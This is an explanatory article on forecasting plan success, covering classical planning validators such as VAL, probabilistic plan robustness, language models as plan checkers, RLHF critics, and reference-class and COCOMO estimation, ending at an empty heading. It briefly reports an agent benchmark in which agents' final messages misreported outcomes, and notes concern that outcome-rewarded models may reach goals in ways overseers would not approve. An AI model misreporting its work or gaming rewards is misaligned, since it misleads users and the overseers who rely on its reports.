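# Predicting whether a plan will succeed before anyone carries it out

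## What a plan-success forecast is and how it is judged

A plan-success forecast is a judgement, made before anyone carries out a plan, of whether the plan will work. Several fields have developed technical methods for making such forecasts. Software managers estimate how long a project will take, planning programs prove that a series of actions reaches the goal, and robot controllers estimate the chance that a grasp will hold. Carrying out the plan usually gives a more trustworthy answer, but it takes time and money and can damage a robot.

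Plan-success forecasts gained a new use when people began asking language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) for instructions. Developers want these models to write helpful plans, and to train a model they need a score for each plan it writes. The score could come from a forecast or from people who followed the plan.

### Valid, feasible, helpful

A plan is a sequence of steps meant to bring about a stated goal from a given starting point. The executor is the person, robot, program, or AI agent that carries it out. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a search engine. Success means that the executor reaches the goal, though many people also want it reached quickly or cheaply.

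The strictest definitions come from classical AI planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a planning task as $\langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $G$ the set of states that meet the goal. The function $\gamma$ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined where the action is not permitted. A plan is executable if every action is permitted in the state where it is taken, and valid if it also ends in a state in $G$. A program can check both by stepping through the plan. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls executable plans "sound" and reserves "optimal" for valid plans of least cost.

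A plan is valid only relative to a model. If the model leaves out that the shop closes at five, a plan to buy paint at six counts as valid. Writing an accurate model is hard, at least for language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, the standard notation for planning tasks, had the right meaning. A checker that uses an incorrect translation can produce a correct proof that applies to a different task from the one intended.

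Whether a plan is feasible depends on who or what carries it out. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that a symbolic plan can establish that picking comes before placing without determining where the robot stands, which grasp it uses or whether the object fits through the gap. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) defines a test called CanPerform that covers part of feasibility. A robot passes the test for a given motion if the motion always keeps the robot's joints within their limits of position, speed and acceleration and never makes the robot collide with itself. The test doesn't consider the task, so a robot can pass with a motion that accomplishes nothing.

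A plan is helpful if people solve the task more accurately or faster with it, and a plan can be valid and feasible without being helpful. Suppose someone wants to know which country gave rise to the sport that the Auckland Aces play. One plan is to find the answer with a single web search. This plan is valid if we assume that a search returns the page that answers the query, and it is feasible because anyone with a browser can carry it out. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers either this plan or one that split the task into two smaller searches. One person who tried the single search landed on an unhelpful page about Super Smash, a New Zealand cricket competition, while everyone who followed the two-search plan got the answer right. Yet when people saw both plans beforehand, most picked the single search.

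In principle, a rich enough model of the world and the executor would make helpfulness a special case of validity. The single-search plan, for example, would be invalid under a model that included how the search engine really behaves. But nobody has such a model of people, who misread steps, skip them or type clumsy queries. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents, and in most of them the steps were correct but the executor carried them out badly.

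Success can also mean different things to different judges. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, some fully completed tasks left the user dissatisfied. Some failed tasks looked finished, in part because the agent's last message misreported what had happened. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a run can also reach its goal after a step that was never permitted, which a record of goals reached would not show. A forecaster therefore has to define success before the forecast can be meaningfully scored.

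### The forms of a forecast and their scores

The simplest forecast is a yes or a no, usually scored by accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecaster was right. Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome happens anyway. For example, forty of the fifty tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built have a valid plan and ten have none, so a forecaster who answers "solvable" every time is right in 80% of cases without examining any of them. The language models in their experiments recognised an unsolvable task in fewer than one attempt in ten, so as forecasters of solvability they could reach 82% at most, barely better than answering "solvable" every time.

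A forecast of effort is a number of hours, days or dollars. The natural way to score it is by the size of its error, but researchers often report correlation instead. Correlation measures how closely forecasts and results rise and fall together along a straight line, and its maximum is 1. An estimator who always forecasts exactly half the true duration has a correlation of 1, even though every forecast is 50% too low.

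A ranking orders plans from best to worst but doesn't show how good any of them is. It is scored here by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the forecaster picks the better of two plans. Random guessing would score 50%.

A probability carries more information than any of these, because it can be wrong in two separate ways. The forecaster may fail to tell good plans from bad ones. Or the forecaster may tell them apart and attach the wrong numbers. Calibration concerns the numbers: of all the plans given a 70% chance, about 70% should succeed. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both faults. For $N$ forecasts it is

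$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A small invented example shows how much a forecaster's ranking and calibration can differ in quality. The forecaster states a chance of success for each of four plans, and then ten people follow each plan.

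| Plan | Stated chance of success | Successes out of ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4 | 0.54 |
| B | 90% | 3 | 0.57 |
| C | 85% | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 80% | 1 | 0.58 |

The forecaster has all six pairs in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. The correlation between the stated chances and the success rates is exactly 1. But the average forecast is 87.5%, and only a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The Brier score over all forty attempts is 0.57, more than twice as bad as saying 50% every time. Someone who knew only the base rate and said 25% each time would have scored 0.188.

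This forecaster is easy to correct. Doubling each stated chance and subtracting 150 percentage points gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which match the outcomes and lower the Brier score to 0.175. Carrying out a handful of plans would be enough to find a rough correction of this kind. But no rule that keeps the plans in the same order can correct a forecaster who ranks them wrongly in some irregular way.

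### How people's comparisons train a language model

The standard way to train a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that actions which earned a high reward become more likely, and a language model's actions are the text it writes. The reward comes from a second model, which developers train to imitate a limited number of human judgements. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that developers avoid having people rate every response because human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, and the same person may rate the same response differently on another day.

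Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the recipe that the company OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start from a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions itself. Then people look at two responses to the same question and pick the better one. From these picks the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output changed to a single number, the score $r$. The training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

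$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If A scores one point more than B, people should pick A 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, they should pick it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write more responses like those that scored well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, because past some point higher scores no longer mean better responses (overoptimisation).

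The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves its result unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that people's comparisons therefore cannot determine an absolute level, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. A reward of 3.2, for example, does not give the probability that a plan will work. When the responses are plans, the reward model ranks them by what people preferred beforehand. Ratings given before the outcome is known are called foresight feedback.

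The word "critic" comes from the last stage of training. The language model writes its response piece by piece but receives a reward only at the end, so the algorithm needs a way to estimate which pieces contributed to it. In the widely used algorithm PPO, a separate model called the critic, or value function, predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. If the critic predicted 0.45 and the finished response receives 0.73, the difference of 0.28 is the "advantage", and the algorithm makes the choice at that point more likely. More broadly, a critic is any learned model that scores a plan or an action by its predicted success, including a reward model.

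GRPO, a newer algorithm, drops the value function. As Lambert describes it, the language model writes several responses to the same question, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The overconfident forecaster's scores in the table, 95, 90, 85 and 80, therefore produce the same advantages as the perfect forecaster's 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the two would train the model equally well. Only the order of the plans and the relative gaps between their scores matter for this purpose. The absolute level matters when somebody has to decide whether a plan is good enough to show to a user.

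### Where execution feedback would enter, and what it costs

Execution feedback is a training signal taken from what happened when someone or something carried out the plan. It can serve directly as the reward. Developers already use it this way for mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is necessary. It can also supply the labels for a critic. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from responses marked 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and which give a probability instead of a bare score. If the labels instead record whether the person who followed the plan succeeded, the result is a critic of helpfulness that can be tested with the Brier score like any other forecaster.

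Either way, people have to follow the plans, which is slow. Balepur and colleagues spent about 4,000 dollars to have 126 people make 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, on quick arithmetic and trivia questions with a limit of three minutes each. Participants earned a dollar a question or course credit. Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they knew the answer after the first attempt, so every comparison between two plans is also a comparison between different people with different skills. The average plan got a little over seven attempts. For a plan that works half the time, seven attempts give a standard error of about 19 percentage points, which is far too large to tell two decent plans apart.

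Training would cost many times more. One pass through 1,000 questions, with eight plans per question, as an algorithm like GRPO might use, and seven people trying each plan, would take 56,000 attempts, or $56,000 at a dollar each. The model would then have changed and would write different plans, which would need new attempts. It also takes months to find out whether a plan for learning to drive or treating a bad back worked.

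Alignment training is meant to make a model do what its developers and users want. Can a learned critic predict how well people will do with an AI's plan accurately enough to replace execution feedback in that training?

Researchers in classical planning derive success from a model of the actions, and they hold that a plan needs no trial if the model is accurate. Software estimators rely on records of past projects. Roboticists usually use a critic trained on many logged attempts, including failures. Some machine-learning researchers now have language models forecast which of two experiments will give the better result. Another view is that forecasts about people are too poor to train on, so people must carry out the plans. A compromise keeps the human evaluators but shows them a simulated outcome before they rate the plan, which makes their rating hindsight feedback. Some safety researchers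 would base rewards on forecasts even where outcomes are easy to obtain, because a model rewarded for outcomes may find ways to achieve them that no overseer would have approved.

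## Deriving success from a model of the actions

If someone has accurately written down what each action requires and what it changes, a computer can calculate whether a plan will succeed. Researchers in classical planning have worked this way since the early 1970s. They treat a forecast that follows from a correct model as a deduction rather than a guess. The calculation gives the same result every time, and how well the plan is written doesn't affect it. If the plan fails, the calculation also identifies the step where it fails.

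### Checking a plan step by step

STRIPS, a notation that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, describes a state of the world as a set of facts. Any fact outside the set counts as false. An action consists of its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The executor may take action $a$ in state $S$ only if $S$ contains all the preconditions, and the next state is then

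$$S' = (S \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

PDDL is built around this scheme. A PDDL model has two parts, a domain that describes the actions and a problem that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, follow the maxim of the language's inventor, Drew McDermott, that a model should contain "physics, not advice", meaning that it should describe how the world behaves without hinting at how to solve the problem. The same model can therefore be used to judge a plan from any source, including a person or a language model.

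Fox and Long illustrate the notation with vehicles that burn fuel. A truck is in Rome with half a tank, and a car is in Paris with a full tank. The goal is to get the truck to Paris and the car to Rome. The truck can drive straight to Paris, but the car has to go through Berlin. The only action is "drive", which has four preconditions. The vehicle must be in the city it leaves, a road must lead to the next city, the tank must be at the stated level, and there must be a lower level for it to drop to. Suppose someone proposes the following plan.

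| Step | Stated fuel use | Unmet precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive the truck from Rome to Paris | half to empty | none | truck in Paris, tank empty |
| 2. Drive the car from Paris to Berlin | full to half | none | car in Berlin, tank half full |
| 3. Drive the car from Berlin to Rome | full to half | the car's tank is full | the step fails |

The planner forgot that the car had already used half its fuel. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the program that planning researchers generally use to catch such mistakes. The program begins with the starting facts, checks each action's preconditions, and then deletes and adds facts as the formula requires. After the last step, it compares the final state with the goal. For the plan above, it would report that step 3 fails and advise setting "the car's tank is full" to true. This advice identifies the missing condition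 but doesn't specify how to fix the plan. The easiest fix here is to change step 3 to "half to empty", which makes the plan valid.

VAL was built for a planning competition in 2002, where it checked several thousand plans. It was later used to plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. The lander's battery charged from solar panels while various activities drained it, so VAL had to solve equations for the charge over time and report any interval in which the charge fell below a safe minimum. Computing success is most attractive in cases like this, because nobody could test a plan on Mars beforehand.

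Checking a plan is also far easier than finding one. The time it takes grows only polynomially with the length of the plan, and a checker can be a program short enough for people to inspect. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) noted that VAL is a complicated C++ program and that parts of PDDL are ambiguous. So they wrote an exact definition of validity for plans whose actions take time, and used a proof assistant to prove that their own checker implements it.

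With such a checker, any remaining error must be in the model. According to the preface to a 2005 workshop volume on verifying planning systems, experience has shown that most errors are there. In one circulated copy of Fox and Long's article, for example, the line that gives the truck its road from Rome to Paris has "acessible" for "accessible". A program that treated the misspelt word as a different kind of fact would find only the truck's route through Berlin. That route takes two drives, and half a tank is enough for only one, so the task would have no valid plan.

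### Uncertain effects and uncertain timing

So far every action has had one certain result, but real grippers slip. Planners can give an action several possible outcomes with a probability for each. They then keep track of $b(s)$, the probability that the world is in state $s$, and update it after every action:

$$b'(s') = \sum_s b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The plan's chance of success is the total probability, after the last step, of the states that meet the goal.

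In an invented example, a robot has to move a ball from room A to room B. Its gripper picks up the ball in 80% of attempts, and the robot keeps hold of the ball on 95% of trips. The plan is to attempt the pick-up twice, drive to room B and let go. If the first attempt works, the second changes nothing.

| After | Ball in gripper | Ball still in room A | Ball dropped on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
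| First pick-up | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second pick-up | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Drive to room B | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.048 |

The plan has a 91.2% probability of success, compared with 76% without the second attempt. Finding out how often the gripper slips still requires trials. But trials of a few actions are enough to forecast every plan that combines them, which takes far fewer trials than testing each plan.

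Timing can also go wrong, because no executor acts at exactly the planned moment. *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans* (Fox, Howey and Long, 2005) measures how much imprecision a plan can tolerate. The method "judders" the plan by shifting the time of every action at random within a set window, and VAL then checks whether the altered copy is valid. By default the program makes 1,000 copies, and the share that are valid estimates the plan's chance of success.

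One of their plans had nine actions, each of which had to fall close to a peak or a trough in a machine's temperature. When the actions were shifted by up to 4 time units in either direction, 122 of the 1,000 copies were valid. This matches a calculation by hand. The plan stays valid if no action shifts by more than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16 units. If the shifts are spread evenly over the window, a single action stays within that limit 79% of the time, and all nine do so about 12% of the time.

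A second plan, from the 2002 competition, was valid, but the planning program had placed its actions only 0.001 time units apart, the minimum the rules allowed. Fox, Howey and Long made 1,000 copies of the plan, varying the starting times and durations by up to 0.001, and only 43.1% of the copies were valid. In 157 of them, the plane took off before the first passenger had finished boarding.

Simulations can be run enough times to support very strong statements about a plan. For example, 459 successful runs in a row give 99% confidence that the plan works more than 99% of the time, because a plan with a 99% or lower chance of success would produce such a streak less than 1% of the time. Balepur and colleagues, who paid people to follow plans, could afford about seven attempts per plan. But the confidence applies only to the kind of error that the simulation includes. Fox, Howey and Long shifted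 every action independently and by amounts of the same size, whereas in practice one late train can delay everything that follows it.

### When parts of the model are in doubt

The 91.2% in the ball example depends on the two pick-up attempts being independent. If instead there is a 20% chance that the gripper has a fault that prevents it from ever lifting this ball, either both attempts work or both fail. The second attempt then doesn't help, and the plan's chance of success is 76% again. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do use a similar gripper in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) to explain why an unknown fact about the world needs different treatment from an action with random results.

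They ask the person who writes the model to mark the places where it may be incomplete. An action can have possible preconditions, possible added facts and possible deleted facts, each with a weight for how likely it is to be real. The weight is ½ if the modeller has no opinion. Every way of settling these doubts gives one complete model, called a completion, so $K$ doubts give $2^K$ completions. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

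$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ succeeds in } D_i} \Pr(D_i).$$

In the worked example, only $p_2$ holds at the start, and the goal is $p_3$. The plan has two steps. Action $a_1$ certainly adds $p_3$ if it runs, but it may require $p_1$, which is false at the start. Action $a_2$ requires only $p_2$, so it can run in any case, but it may or may not add $p_3$, and it may delete $p_1$. Each of these three uncertain features is either present or absent, so the model has eight possible completions.

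| Completion | $a_1$ requires $p_1$ | $a_2$ adds $p_3$ | $a_2$ deletes $p_1$ | Plan | Probability, all weights 0.5 | Probability, first weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
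| 6 | no | yes | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |

The plan fails only if $a_1$ can't run and $a_2$ doesn't add $p_3$. It therefore succeeds in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is ¾ if all completions are weighted equally. If the modeller thinks it 90% likely that $a_1$ requires $p_1$, the robustness falls to 0.55.

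Both figures rest on the generous assumption that an action whose preconditions are unmet does nothing and the executor carries on. Under the stricter rule of STRIPS, one such action makes the whole plan fail, so completions 1 and 2 also become failures. The robustness then drops to ½ with equal weights and to 0.1 with the weight of 0.9. A forecaster therefore has to know how the executor reacts when a step goes wrong. People often improvise, which neither rule describes.

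The weights are a modeller's opinions, but each is about a small, separate question that somebody can investigate, such as whether a particular gripper lifts heavy balls. This makes them easier to examine than an overall hunch about the plan.

### Language models as plan checkers

Writing a formal model takes expertise, and most plans exist only in ordinary language. A language model could judge such a plan directly, or it could translate the plan into formal notation for a program to check. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on problems from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks described in words. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 had to decide whether each plan was valid. In the translation condition, they saw one worked example and then wrote a formal description of the plan and its goal. This description went to NuSMV,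 a model checker, which is a program that searches a formal system for violations of a stated property. If NuSMV couldn't read the translation, the researchers recorded the plan as undecided and left it out of the accuracy figure.

| Model and method | Undecided | Accuracy on the rest | Correct verdicts among all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
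| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, translation | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. About 58% of the plans were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been more accurate than using GPT-4o's translations. When GPT-4o judged the plans directly, most of its errors were rejections of valid plans. It rejected about a third of the valid plans, but 97% of the plans it accepted were valid.

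The model checker made neither model more accurate. Ramani and colleagues still favour it because its verdicts come with a formal guarantee, but that guarantee applies only to the translated plan. They found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Dantas and colleagues likewise report a low rate of faithful translations into PDDL. On tasks like these, where the description states every rule, a strong language model's verdicts are already nearly perfect without the checker.

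Longer plans may be harder to check. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn from short plans to check plans of any length. They proved that it can do so in domains where every action actually changes each fact listed as its effect. The driving example is such a domain, because a truck can only leave a city it is in. A transformer can therefore determine whether the truck is in Rome by counting arrivals and departures, and transformers are good at counting.

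Counting fails if an action can "add" a fact that already holds. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag, whether or not one is already there, and another removes all the red balls. After three additions and one removal, the bag contains a red ball unless the removal came last. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some domains of this kind fall outside the class their guarantee covers, and transformers trained on such problems tend to fail on longer plans. VAL avoids this problem because it updates the state after every step.

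Some researchers have trained specialised checkers for plans that have no formal model. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one for plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. They argue that fluent descriptions easily mislead a language model reading such a plan. In their example, every step sounds sensible, but two image files, a poster and a chart, have each been sent to the tool meant for the other. Their verifier represents the plan as a graph, with tool calls as points and dependencies as arrows. A neural network then scores the whole plan and each point and arrow.

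A network that scores plans needs examples of bad plans to learn from. Hao and colleagues made them from good plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting intermediate steps or merging several steps into one. The network learned to give lower scores to plans with more damage. When a new plan scores too low, a language model edits the riskiest parts, and the system keeps the edit only if it raises the score.

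On one set of AI workflow tasks, 34.2% of GPT-4o's original plans matched the reference plan exactly. The figure fell to 31.2% after GPT-4o reviewed its own plans, and rose to 43.8% with the graph-based verifier. The verifier is a learned critic, but it learned to predict how closely a plan resembles a reference plan. Nobody ran the tools to see whether the plans worked, so a good plan that differed from the reference counted as a failure.

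### A validator as the reward

When an accurate formal model does exist, checking plans against it can replace execution feedback in training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this with VAL. They used a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 40,000 planning problems from ten domains. A conventional planning program had solved each problem, and they trained one copy of the model to imitate the solutions. After three passes through the data, 82.9% of its plans for new problems in the same domains were valid.

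Another copy imitated the solutions for only one pass, in a more compact format, after which 51.9% of its plans were valid. It then trained with GRPO on rewards based on VAL's reports. A valid plan received 1, a sequence of permitted actions that missed the goal received 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition received −0.1. Unreadable output received 0, slightly more than a readable plan with an unmet precondition. Even with an exact validator, people have to choose the reward for each outcome. The share of valid plans rose to 80.1% within half a pass and was 78.1% after a full one.

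Belcamino and colleagues then gave both models 500 problems from two domains that were not used in training. Neither model produced a valid plan. Most of the plans followed the notation and few broke a precondition, but they looped without getting closer to the goal. VAL was just as exact in the new domains as in the old ones. The skill didn't transfer even though the reward had been perfect, so an accurate critic alone would not guarantee that a language model writes good plans for unfamiliar tasks.

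The experiment used one small model and ten training domains, and larger models plan much better (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). Its more lasting result is that the model improved without anyone or anything carrying out a plan. The main drawback was computing time, since a pass of reward training took about five times as long as a pass of imitation.

### What the model leaves out

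The main objection to deriving success from a model is that a proof of validity covers only the facts and goals in the model. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang's *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a robot that delivers parts from a 3D printer to a worker. A hot part needs coolant before delivery, but the robot's model contains no fact about temperature, so the one-step plan "deliver" is valid in the model whether the part is hot or cold. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do's robustness measure wouldn't help, because it covers only the gaps that the modeller suspected.

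Sharma and colleagues also observe that leaving a fact out of a model entirely can only make the goal look easier to reach, because the omission removes preconditions and never adds any. Since every such error biases the forecast towards success, the errors don't cancel out over many plans.

Goals can be incomplete too. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines the problem formally. Let $G^H$ be the goal a person states and $G^*$ the goal the person really has. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan $\pi$ whose final state, according to the robot's model, contains everything in $G^H$ but not everything in $G^*$. For example, a robot asked for a cup of tea could make it from stale leaves, a valid plan that would disappoint the person. Since a single such plan is enough to make a goal misaligned, most short requests would be misaligned under this definition. Howey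 and colleagues had already acknowledged that no planning language can express some of the goals people have, which may be "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable".

Planning researchers reply that an incomplete model can be repaired, and that a program can do part of the repair. Sharma and colleagues have the robot watch people who know the task. In one example, a person packs three items in eight steps, opening a second box for the last item, while the robot's model allows a seven-step plan that stacks everything in one box. If the person is competent, the extra step must have a purpose missing from the model, which in this case is to protect a fragile item. The program searches for the smallest additions to the model that would make the person's plan the best one. It then chooses a plan that works under as many candidate models as possible. In tests on standard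 planning problems with facts removed, this raised the success rate with little extra effort. But the method assumes that demonstrators always act optimally, and the robot learns nothing from a demonstration that is already optimal under its model.

Mechergui and Sreedharan let the robot ask a person questions to learn their true goal. People don't mention requirements that they can't imagine being violated, such as tea containing water, so asking "is that all you want?" doesn't work. Instead, the person describes a plan that they believe would work, such as fetching a ladder and taking the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot may be unable to climb ladders, but it can work out the final state that the person expects, which must include the true goal. It then asks whether individual facts matter, such as the leaves being good or the ladder having been used. It stops when it has a plan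 that must satisfy the true goal or knows that it can't reach that goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the procedure always ends in one of these two ways, and in their tests it needed fewer questions than asking about everything.

The proof assumes that the robot knows what the person believes about it, and that the model already has a term for everything the person cares about. Both assumptions are reasonable in a kitchen with a short list of objects. They are much less reasonable for the advice people seek from language models, where a person also carries out the plan and may fail even if the plan is correct.

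## Estimating success from the record of past projects

The outcomes of similar past plans reflect factors that a formal model leaves out, even ones nobody has identified. Many psychologists and software estimators therefore treat these outcomes as the best guide to a new plan. They ask how long similar projects usually take before considering the details of the new one.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member wrote down how much longer the textbook would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the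 others had taken seven to ten years. Yet a few minutes earlier, his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They argued that planners focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no unusual weather, and each of these problems seems unlikely on its own. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all ten is about 60%. Wishful thinking can add to the error, though people also underestimate when they are penalized for it.

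Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The average forecast was 33.9 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

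The forecasts still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Multiplying every forecast by 1.6 would have removed the average error, but a student would have needed other students' results, or a record of their own, to know the multiplier.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while forecasting. The students talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about earlier work. When they did recall missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that wouldn't happen again. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the forecast. People who forecast somebody else's completion time relied more on the past and overestimated the time needed.

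### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps, which they illustrated with a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a new book. The publisher first chooses a reference class, such as novels of the same type, and then finds out how books in that class sold. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies. In the third step the publisher reads the manuscript and makes an intuitive estimate, say 12,000. The fourth step is to ask how predictable sales are. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better in a share $p$ of cases, then $2p - 1$ is a rough stand-in for $\rho$, the correlation between forecasts and results. A pairwise accuracy of 80% gives 0.6. The last step moves the intuitive estimate towards the average:

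$$\text{forecast} = \text{average} + \rho\,(\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{average}).$$

The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. A publisher who picked the better seller only half the time would have a $\rho$ of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

The range around the forecast narrows more slowly than most people expect as the correlation $\rho$ rises. Under standard statistical assumptions, its width is the width for the whole class multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The range is 92% as wide as the range for the class at a correlation of 0.4, and still 80% as wide at 0.6.

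Governments use a simpler version for large construction projects. They collect the cost overruns of past projects of the same kind and use them to set a percentage, called an uplift, that they add to the new budget. For example, if 80% of past projects overran by 45% or less, a ministry that accepts a one-in-five risk of going over budget would add 45%. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), forecasts of this kind supplied the uplifts that the British Treasury and transport ministry require. Planners may argue for a smaller uplift because their own project is safer than the others. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can bring the bias back and should rest on strong evidence.

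Choosing the class also takes judgement. For a new novel, the same author's earlier books are the closest match, but there may be only three of them, while the class of all novels is large but very mixed. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also acknowledges that a record of past cases can't be used to predict an outcome more extreme than any in it.

A more serious limitation for judging an AI's plans is that two plans for the same task usually belong to the same reference class, so the record gives both the same forecast. The correction formula doesn't help to choose between them either, because it moves all the intuitive estimates in the class towards the average without changing their order. Reference classes can therefore correct a forecaster's calibration, but ranking plans within a class requires another method.

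### A formula fitted to past projects

A record can support finer distinctions if it includes the features of each project as well as the result. Software researchers have fitted formulas to such records since the 1960s. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 with a database of 63 projects. The simplest version, Basic COCOMO, is

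$$E = a \times S^{\,b},$$

where $E$ is the effort in person-months and $S$ is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code. For a small team writing a familiar kind of software, $a$ is 2.4 and $b$ is 1.05.

For a 10,000-line program, $10^{1.05}$ is 11.22, and multiplying by 2.4 gives 26.9 person-months. A second formula, $2.5 \times E^{0.38}$, converts this effort, $E$, into 8.7 months of calendar time, which means a team of about three. For software that must run within tight hardware constraints, $a$ is 3.6 and $b$ is 1.20, and the same 10,000 lines take 57 person-months. Because $b$ is above 1, doubling the size slightly more than doubles the effort.

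Intermediate COCOMO multiplies the result by 15 factors, such as the required reliability and the ability of the staff. For the small team, its estimate starts at 35.9 person-months, falls to 17.8 if both analysts and programmers have the highest ratings, and rises to 74.4 if both have the lowest. Boehm reports that Basic COCOMO came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of the projects in the database, and Intermediate COCOMO for 78%. But Boehm had fitted the formulas to those same projects, and matching them is easier than forecasting new ones. The estimator also has to guess the number of lines of code before anyone has written them.

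Researchers usually score an estimate by its relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{|\text{actual effort} - \text{estimated effort}|}{\text{actual effort}}.$$

If the program in the example actually took 40 person-months, the Basic COCOMO estimate of 26.9 would have an error of 33%. The average of this error over many projects is called MMRE or MAPE. Another common measure, PRED(25), is the share of estimates with an error of at most 25%, which would not include this one.

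The average percentage error has a limit for underestimates but not for overestimates. An estimate that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. In one experiment, 14 project leaders estimated the effort for a finished project that had taken eight person-months. Their average estimate was 28.4 person-months, an error of 255%, while an estimate of zero would have had an error of 100%.

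### Experts against formulas

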